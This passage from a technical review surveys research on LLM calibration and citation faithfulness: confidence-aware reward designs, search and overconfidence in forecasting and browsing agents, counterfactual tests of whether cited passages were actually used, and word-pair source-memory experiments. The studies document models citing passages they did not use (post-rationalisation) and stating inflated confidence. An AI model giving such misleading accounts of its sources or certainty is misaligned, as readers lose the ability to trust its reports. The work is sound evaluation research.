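### Rewards for accurate confidence

If training rewards only correct answers, a model loses nothing by stating 100% every time. Xuan and colleagues therefore added confidence to the reward. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. Their first reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

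$$R=y-\lambda(q-y)^2$$

On the rodeo question with $\lambda=1$, a model that answers "Idaho" with 80% confidence gets a reward of $1-0.04=0.96$, and one that answers "Texas" with 80% confidence gets $-0.64$. The weakness is at zero confidence, where "Idaho" gets $1-1=0$ and "Texas" also gets 0, so a model that always expresses no confidence has no incentive to find the right answer.

Their *margin-separated calibration reward* (MSCR) prevents this by always paying at least 1 for a correct answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one:

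$$R_{\mathrm{MSCR}}=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\-\beta_2q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how much the stated confidence affects the reward. If both are 0.5, the reward is $1+0.5\times0.96=1.48$ for "Idaho" at 80% confidence and $-0.32$ for "Texas" at 80%. At zero confidence, the rewards are 1 and 0.

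With both weights at 0.5, every MSCR reward is exactly 1.5 times the Brier reward with $\lambda=1/3$, which Xuan and colleagues also tested. Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change which attempts are better, so any difference between those two methods must come from other weights. But unequal weights reward the model for misstating its confidence. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most on average by stating 67%.

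The next table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC on Natural Questions for three search agents.

| Model | Reward for correctness only | Brier reward, $\lambda=1$ | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528, 0.600 | 22.3%, 0.091, 0.941 | 45.5%, 0.303, 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363, 0.563 | 65.2%, 0.221, 0.693 | 69.3%, 0.238, 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452, 0.634 | 28.5%, 0.115, 0.918 | 45.5%, 0.272, 0.724 |

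With $\lambda=1$, the 3B model had excellent calibration but only about half its former accuracy, and the 4B model also lost many correct answers. MSCR improved calibration less but kept accuracy about the same or raised it. It also improved results on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions were not used in training. For the 3B model, it lowered ECE from 0.610 to 0.192 and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763.

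Xuan and colleagues attribute MSCR's success to its strict separation between rewards for right and wrong answers. The comparison with $\lambda=1$ supports this, but the one with $\lambda=1/3$ doesn't, because that version also separates them. Its reward is at least 0.67 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. On Natural Questions, the 3B model's ECE was 0.307 with this version, almost the same as the 0.303 with MSCR.

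The trained models may also have learned only to sort answers into "trust" and "don't trust", which is useful but less informative than a probability. For the 3B and 4B models, ECE and Brier score after MSCR training are almost identical on every question set. This would happen if the models nearly always stated a confidence near 0% or 100%, because both measures would then roughly equal the share of answers the models sorted wrongly.

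The benefits of MSCR partly carried over to other tools. With live web search, both versions of the 3B model answered 76% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, and Xuan and colleagues report that the version trained with MSCR was better calibrated. They also report improvements from applying MSCR to a model that ran code to solve math problems. That model's calibration on the AIME remained poor, which they take as a sign that its reasoning ability limits how well it can judge its answers.

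MSCR did less well in an independent test by Xu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B search agents with several methods and evaluated them on eight question sets. Compared with a reward for correctness only, MSCR lowered average ECE from 0.518 to 0.300, but it also lowered average accuracy from 37.0% to 33.5%. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.270 to 0.424. Its results therefore seem to depend on the details of training, even with models of the same family and size.

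The paper's own method, DualStake, treats confidence like a bet. A fully correct answer at 80% earns 0.8, and a completely wrong one loses 0.8. DualStake scores the confidence stated after the last search and after the answer this way, ignoring differences among values below 10% and among values above 90%. Average ECE was 0.178, with accuracy at 37.5%. This bet doesn't reward graded confidence either. If an answer has a 60% chance of being fully correct and is otherwise completely wrong, the model earns the most on average by stating 90% or more.

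Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's token probabilities after training, had the lowest average ECE in the comparison, at 0.151. But its AUROC was only 0.538, and its Brier score on nearly every question set was close to 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. The adjustment apparently replaced overconfidence with confidence near 50% on almost every question.

### Where search helps

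The experiments with Qwen models cover trivia and mathematics. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested search on forecasting, where the model's answer is a probability. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to forecast 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five points in each question's lifetime, with and without web search. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date.

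They compared the model's Brier score with that of the market price at the time:

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A score of 0 matches the market, and a positive score beats it. Search improved the overall score of every model, by between 0.14 and 0.59. The benefit varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in BSS |
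|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

On political questions, GPT-5.2's Brier score was about the same as the market's without search (−0.005) but 48% worse with search (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages contain more of the useful information for some subjects than for others.

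These results are less precise than they look in the table. Each subject has only 30 questions, the five forecasts on a question are related, and there are no confidence intervals. The small average losses in politics and science could be due to chance. Search also produced its largest gains just before questions closed, when the market is often nearly certain and dividing by its score magnifies changes.

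The Brier score reflects more than calibration, so GPT-5.2's worse score in politics could mean that search made it overconfident or that search shifted its forecasts toward the wrong outcome. *TimeSeek* therefore shows that search can make probabilities better or worse, but not that it does so by inflating confidence.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report what looks like a much larger benefit from search. They took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%.

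The task was to guess how confident the scientists were, and a model could do that perfectly while being badly overconfident in its own answers. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a calibration gain in general question answering. The IPCC also prints the labels directly after the sentences in its public reports, so a search could have found the hidden answer. The result supports Lacombe and colleagues' interpretation that access to information matters more than longer reasoning, but it provides little evidence on whether searching makes a model's confidence in its own answers more accurate.

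### Search agents since 2025

Researchers had linked search to overconfidence before the experiments with Qwen. Xuan and colleagues cite BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and its Chinese counterpart. On both, browsing agents had higher calibration error than models without tools. On questions this hard, a search can easily turn up a convincing wrong answer.

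Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, made such tests easier to interpret by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They tested the same agents on 830 of the BrowseComp questions with two search methods. One was BM25, which matches words, and the other was a stronger method based on a language model. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error.

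| Model | BM25 | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6%, 69.0% | 35.4%, 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5%, 22.0% | 36.1%, 12.8% |
| o3 | 49.3%, 12.6% | 63.5%, 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9%, 13.5% | 70.1%, 9.1% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was about three to four times as large, so using a search tool doesn't by itself determine how overconfident a model is. Better search reduced calibration error in three of the four models, though their stated confidence may have changed little. If GPT-4.1's calibration error is close to the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, its confidence rose only from about 84% to 90% while its accuracy more than doubled.

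Newer agents still vary a good deal in calibration. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 similar questions that require Korean web pages, and it allowed each agent ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 45.7%, but had a calibration error of 31.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest calibration error, 17.7%, but was right only 30.0% of the time. Neither this benchmark nor BrowseComp-Plus tested the same models without search, so their results don't show whether searching made calibration better or worse.

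*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026), a small audit, varied the difficulty of the search instead. It gave agents 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The folder contained either just the documents needed for the answer or those documents among many others. The agents could search the files and run Python. With the smaller folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and was right 83% of the time. With the full folder, its accuracy fell to 79%, but its average confidence, calculated from the audit's published groups, fell by less than a point, to about 98%.

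Anthropic's Fable 5 lowered its confidence more when the search was harder. By the same calculation, its average confidence fell from 92% to 88%, while accuracy on the answers with a stated confidence fell from 89% to about 81%. It gave more than half of its answers in the full folder after its search budget had run out, which may have given it a clearer reason for doubt than the documents did.

The automatic grader probably made both models look more overconfident than they were. It marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six agents in the audit, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading reduced that to about 50%.

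## Experiments that edit the documents to find where an answer came from

When a model outputs that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that states this, it may have taken the answer from the passage, or recalled it from its training and then picked a passage that matched. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by editing the passages and asking the question again.

### Correct and faithful citations

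*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also helped cause the model to make the statement. In one example, passage 1 states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and passage 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model learned the answer from passage 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and then cites passage 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, a case of *post-rationalisation*. Citing passage 2 because it contains the word "Berlin" is neither correct nor faithful.

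Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or cite itself. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) is about getting models to cite their own memory.

The definition of a faithful citation leads to two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't either. Each test checks only a necessary condition, so passing one doesn't prove that a citation is faithful.

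### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues used the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. Two or three words with no context are not evidence for anything, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage.

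The new answer still contained the phrase in 63 to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had treated it as relevant but not cited it. The often-quoted figure that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised is therefore the highest of three results from one model. Wallat and colleagues describe their experiments as limited and note that the test works only if the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer.

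Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

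The control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the four added words. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, removing those words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and every switch is due to the added words.

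The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages because they were cited, so the model cited them 100% of the time without the added words. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the added words accounted for a switch in 11 to 20% of cases.

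The next table gives the main results. It shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before the passage was altered. The last three columns show results for search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
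|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the original model's results on them as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses web text and has longer answers, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains its much lower rate.

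Rewarding correct answers didn't make the citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ from the original model by a statistically significant amount on any of the four sets. R-Search did worse on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 points. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but it could have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the rewards never depended on which passage the model cited. The search agents that Xuan and colleagues trained on correctness alone had a similar problem, since nothing in their reward discouraged overconfidence.

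Khan and Bhuyan can't rule out a benefit that appears only when an agent chooses its evidence, because they turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. The comparison is also limited because the agents declined different numbers of questions. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 42% of Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, and the table covers only the questions each model answered in the required format.

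A moved citation can also be interpreted in more than one way. The altered passage does contain the words the researchers added, so the model may be citing it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction to answer from the passages. Even a clearly wrong citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model might have learned Ledger's role from the passage about him and then chosen what to cite by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced citations to particular internal components of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they rely heavily on such shallow matching of names. To find out where the answer came from, researchers have to change the fact in the passages.

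### Replacing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this with *counterfactual substitution*, which replaces a fact in the supplied passages with a false one to see which value the model reports. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, for example, it might answer 2007.
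2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. If the number is also in the question, they discard the case, because the model could read it there.
3. They replace the number with a false value, such as 1967, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. If the model now reports 1967, they count the claim as coming from the context. If it still reports 2007, they count it as coming from memory. If it reports neither, they leave the case undecided.

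Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The date is absurd, but it came from the cited text. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, and given passages that dated it to 1866, the same model correctly answered 1037. It again cited two passages, although neither could have supplied that year.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test with 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset. Between 19% and 24% of cases were undecided. The table gives the share of decided claims that came from memory, with 95% confidence intervals.

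| Model | Claims from memory | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often than smaller ones, though most of the evidence for this comes from the two smallest models and the largest. The 3B and 7B models relied on memory at nearly the same rate. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model.

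A larger model presumably remembers more facts, so it has more chances to prefer its memory to a document. Abbas and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters, but *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested larger models of that time on documents with false values. Two leading models differed widely in how often they kept a correct unaided answer when the document was wrong. Claude Opus kept its answer 59% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. These rates can't be compared with those in the table, because they exclude questions that the model couldn't answer unaided.

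The result also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. Abbas and colleagues normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years, but they tried smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

*ClashEval* found the same pattern with other kinds of fact. One of its documents gave the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, 30 mg, while GPT-4o's unaided answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted the document's dose when it was changed to 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when it was changed to 300 mg. The more confident a model was in its unaided answer, as measured by token probability, the less often it followed the document. Models don't always favor documents closer to their own answers, however. *Task Matters* (2025) reports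 that models showed no strong preference for more plausible passages on tasks that require using the passage.

These rates are harder to interpret when an edited value is far from the original. A model may reasonably reject an impossible date, and the test then counts its answer as coming from memory even if the model would have used the original passage. Abbas and colleagues therefore consider the smallest change the fairest test of where an answer came from. The Seljuk example is a poor one by this standard because the false date is more than 800 years off. This happened because their program treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and scaled all others up or down. Leaving out the claims affected by this and two similar faults lowered the 7B model's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

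An earlier error had a much larger effect. The researchers had at first edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 could have read the title. They discovered this when people labelled a sample by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The two sets of labels differed in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of the unedited titles. After the researchers edited the titles and dropped cases where the true value was in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The uncorrected rates had all been between 12% and 22%, even on two other question sets, and Abbas and colleagues had initially taken this consistency as a sign that the result was stable.

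In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value from the passages, gave the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The test wasn't designed for such answers, and the 7B model gave only one. The table counts them as coming from context, and leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human judges tended to disagree with the automatic labels on these answers. In a later check of 120 answers from the 14B model, the judges' majority verdict matched 83% of the labels, and most of the mismatches were on answers that followed a passage while objecting to it.

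This kind of answer probably serves readers best because it shows both sources and the conflict between them. But a model can also object too much to a document's claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet accurately conveyed documents with conflicting claims only 66.7% of the time when asked directly. When asked to reason first, it often treated such a document as a parody or thought experiment.

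### Why checking for support doesn't help

For Qwen2.5-7B, 35 of the 426 decided claims came from memory. All 35 carried a citation, as did 96% of the claims from context, so a citation did not help a reader tell the two apart. Among cited claims, 8.6% (35 of 408) came from memory, almost the same share as among all decided claims (8.2%).

The usual way to check a citation is to ask whether the cited passage supports the statement. This can't detect post-rationalisation when the passage is unedited. If the passage gives 1037 as the start of the Seljuk Empire and the model writes 1037, the passage supports the answer whether the model read the date or remembered it, so even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

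Abbas and colleagues tried support checking on the answers from their experiment, using a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. On all six main models, its AUROC for identifying claims from memory was indistinguishable from 0.5, the score for guessing. Three other checkers did no better. The experiment doesn't support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that this failure comes from the nature of post-rationalisation rather than from a weak checker. The checker saw the edited passages, in which the date was 1866. None of the 35 claims from memory had its value in the passage it cited, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims from context did, so a good checker should have caught nearly all of the 35.

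Models that check whether a passage supports a claim are known to miss changed numbers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested models on pairs of Wikipedia sentences that differed only in a number, asking whether each version supported a given claim. Qwen3-8B judged both versions correctly in 84% of pairs. Training it on claims with altered numbers reduced this to 54%, because it began to accept numbers that were only close, such as $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". Training it on sentence pairs like those in the test raised the figure to 97%. A checker this accurate would probably do well on the edited passages, but it still couldn't show whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory when the passage is unedited and the two agree.

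### Probabilities with and without the passages

If the text of an answer doesn't reveal its source, the probabilities behind it might. Abbas and colleagues looked at the point in each answer where the model wrote the disputed value. They measured the probability of that value and the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is low when the model strongly favors one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

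$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. They took both measurements with and without the passages in the prompt, then tested how well each measurement distinguished claims from memory from claims from context. The table gives the AUROC for three of the six models.

| Measurement at the disputed value | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
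| Probability, with passages | 0.502 | 0.477 | 0.457 |
| Entropy, with passages | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.457 |
| Probability, without passages | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.673 |
| Entropy, without passages | 0.778 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| Change in entropy | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.697 |

With the passages present, the model's certainty about the value was almost no help in determining where the value came from. The same was true of the 1.5B and 3B models. The smallest model was an exception, but only six of its claims came from memory, too few to interpret. The only useful measures were how certain the model was without the passages and how much the passages changed that certainty.

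In an invented example, a model given no passages assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of France and "Idaho" a probability of 0.4 as the answer to the rodeo question. Passages that contain the two answers could raise both probabilities to 0.99. A reader would then need the original probabilities to tell which answer the model already knew.

This is the finding in *Cited but Unused* that bears most directly on stated confidence. If a model based its stated confidence only on how likely its answer seems given the documents, that confidence couldn't show whether the answer came from them. The study didn't ask models to state their confidence, though, and Ni and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability are only loosely related. *Cited but Unused* also didn't examine the models' internal activity, which may contain information about the source that the output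 probabilities lack.

If the model's memory and accurate passages both support an answer, the answer is probably right whichever source the model used, so equal certainty in the two cases isn't necessarily a calibration error.

### What the model knew and what it used

Even the measurements without passages don't directly show which source a model used. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value without passages.

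| Without passages, the model | From memory | From context | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| could produce the value | 29 | 191 | 13.2% |
| could not produce the value | 6 | 199 | 2.9% |

Most of the claims from memory are in the first row. The model was more likely to use its memory when it knew the value, but even then it followed the edited passage in 191 of 220 cases.

The AUROC of 0.776 for the change in entropy therefore comes partly from separating facts the model knew from facts it didn't. When Abbas and colleagues considered only the claims in the first row, the AUROC fell to 0.651. A reader would most want a reliable signal for these claims, because the model could have used either source.

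The 191 claims also show that different tests of dependence can give different results. Zhou, Sang and colleagues removed information and checked whether the answer stayed the same, which tests whether the model needed that information. By that standard, these answers mostly didn't depend on the passages, since the model could give the same value without them. They did depend on the passages by the substitution test, which shows which source prevails when memory and passage conflict, since the model changed its answer when the passages changed. Neither test directly shows how the model reached its original answer, when its memory and the passages agreed.

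Another problem with removing passages one at a time is that removing one changes little when several contain the same fact, because the model can still use the others. Abbas and colleagues found that this kind of test separated memory from context only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited only the two passages it should have. Removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited passages changed the answer or its citations. Some of these changes may have occurred because the model is sensitive to the prompt as a whole, not because it used a particular fact.

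### When a warning is worth giving

A program could use these measurements to warn readers that a cited claim may have come from memory. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the *precision* of the warnings, the share of them that are right, and on how harmful the two kinds of error are. Let $p$ be the precision and let the cost of a false warning be 1. Let $c$ be the cost of leaving a claim from memory without a warning. Each correct warning saves $c$, and each false one costs 1, so the average gain per warning is

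$$pc-(1-p)=p(1+c)-1$$

This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If both errors are equally bad, $c=1$ and more than half the warnings must be right. If failing to flag a claim that came from memory is three times as bad as a false warning, $c=3$ and more than a quarter must be right. The second assumption may be more realistic, because a false warning only makes the reader check a sound citation, while a missed case leaves the reader wrong about where the claim came from.

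Abbas and colleagues achieved their highest precision, 0.45, with Qwen2.5-14B. At $c=1$, each warning would increase the total loss from errors by $0.10$ on average, so giving no warnings is better. At $c=3$, each warning would reduce the loss by $0.80$ on average. They calculate that warnings at this ratio would reduce the total loss by 32% for the 14B model, but by only 7% for the 1.5B model, 3% for Llama, and not at all for the other three models.

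Claims from memory are rare, which is a large part of the problem. A program that warned about every claim Qwen2.5-7B could have produced unaided would catch 29 of the 35 claims from memory but also give 191 false warnings, for a precision of 13.2%. Its warnings would be worthwhile only if missing a claim from memory is at least 6.6 times as bad as giving a false warning.

The measurements would also be less accurate in practice, because the number to examine in each answer wouldn't be identified in advance. When Abbas and colleagues scored every eligible number in the 7B model's answers and used the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The method also requires token probabilities with and without the passages, which closed frontier models don't provide.

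### Why the rates differ

The studies report rates of unfaithful citation from about 1% to 57%, but they count different things.

| Study | Model | Edit to the passages | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Command R+ | Add a short phrase from the answer | The citation moves to the edited passage | 12–57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Qwen2.5-7B and three agents | Add four words from the answer | The citation moves to the edited passage | 3–19% |
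| Abbas and colleagues | Five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B | Replace a number throughout | The answer keeps the original number | 1–16% |

The first two tests check for citations that depend on matching words, and the third checks for answers that don't depend on the passages. A model can fail one kind of test and pass the other. It might take Ledger's name from the right passage but cite the wrong one, or remember a date and cite the passage that originally contained it. On QAMPARI questions, Qwen2.5-7B's citation moved 9.1% of the time, while 2.4% of its answers stayed the same after substitution, though the second figure is based on three cases.

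Abbas and colleagues attribute the 57% partly to a condition designed to provoke the behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and Bhuyan used nearly the same condition, with uncited passages from the original search results, and got 14.0% on Natural Questions. Some of the gap comes from how the studies counted cases. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the chosen phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers. If the same was true after they altered the passages, counting only those answers would raise their 14% to at most about 23%.

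The rest of the gap may come from the models and their instructions. Cohere's template for Command R+ has the model choose which documents to cite, write an answer without citations, and then rewrite it with them. This could encourage the model to fit citations to an answer it has already written. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt asked for a single answer with exactly one citation per sentence. Prompts also affected the substitution test. When Abbas and colleagues went from no worked examples in the prompt to four, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%.

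## Tests of whether a model remembers who supplied a piece of information

Editing the passages can reveal which source a model used, but someone reading an ordinary answer can only ask the model where the answer came from. The reply is useful only if the model can distinguish what other people supplied from what it produced itself.

Psychologists call the corresponding human ability *reality monitoring*, which means telling what one perceived from what one imagined. They often test it with familiar word pairs. Some pairs appear complete, such as "Bacon and Eggs". Others show only the first letter of the second word, as in "Batman and R____", so the participant must think of "Robin". Later, the participant sees only "Batman" and must say whether they saw or imagined the second word. *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions* and *Reality monitoring impairment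 in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* describe versions with 144 pairs in six blocks, each with its own study phase and test.

According to the theory behind these tests, people have no direct record of a memory's source and infer it from cues. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* summarizes the main ones: memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. How a memory was formed can therefore affect how accurately people judge its source. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) found that people judged the source more accurately for pairs they had spoken aloud than for pairs they had only thought.

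### Judging the source straight away

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted the word-pair test for six open models: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the larger Llama 4, and four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters. Each trial gave the model a first word and either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. The model rated how related the two words were, judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (self-generated), and rated its confidence in that judgment from 1 to 6.

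In the first experiment, the models judged immediately whether words were their own or had been supplied to them. They did all four tasks either in a single reply or over four turns. Every model identified all of its own words correctly in both formats, but accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of them right in a single reply and 100% over four turns, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma got only 47.9% over four turns.

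The perfect score for self-generated words doesn't necessarily show that the model remembered their source, because the blank was still in the prompt and the model could look it up. Most models also tended to answer "internal". Over four turns, the small Gemma model answered "internal" for all of its own words, but also for 52% of the supplied ones.

Some errors on supplied words began before the source judgment, when the model wrote a different word from the one it had to copy. Ranjan and colleagues call this a *reading hallucination*. It was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment, cutting the odds of a correct one by a factor of about 47. But if a model replaces the supplied word with its own, "internal" is arguably the right answer.

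Misreading doesn't explain all the source errors, though. When the small Gemma model went from a single reply to four turns, the share of supplied words it misread fell from 63.2% to 10.4%, but its source accuracy on the words it had copied correctly also fell, from 100% to 53.5%.

In this experiment, confidence was higher when the judgment was correct and lower when the model had misread the word. But it averaged 5.77 out of 6 for supplied words and only 5.51 for self-generated ones, even though the models never got the self-generated words wrong.

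### Judging the source after a delay

In the second experiment, the model first worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs. Half the pairs had the second word supplied, and half had a blank for the model to fill. The model then saw the first word of each pair and judged whether the second had been supplied or self-generated. Across 4,800 such conversations, accuracy was 66.4% for supplied words and 47.6% for self-generated ones, so the advantage had reversed.

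In half of the conversations, the model also received feedback on whether its previous response was correct. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the reported accuracies because each conversation contained equal numbers of both kinds of word.

| Condition | Supplied words correct | Self-generated words correct | All words correct | Answers of "external" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
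| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

Without feedback, the models favored the answer "external", which made them more accurate on supplied words and less accurate on their own. Feedback removed that preference and nearly closed the gap, but it didn't raise overall accuracy.

The average conceals large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues separated the ability to discriminate from a preference for one answer with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

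$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of self-generated words that the model labels "internal", $F$ is the share of supplied words that it labels "internal", and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of words scores 0, even if it favors one label. A model that favors neither label and scores 2 is correct about 84% of the time.

Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. Feedback raised its score after 10 pairs to 2.28 but lowered the small Gemma model's score to −0.95, which means that reversing the Gemma model's answers would have made them more accurate.

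With feedback, misreading no longer accounted for the errors. The models correctly judged the source of 53.4% of the supplied words they had copied properly and 58.8% of those they had misread. Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading by 3.7.

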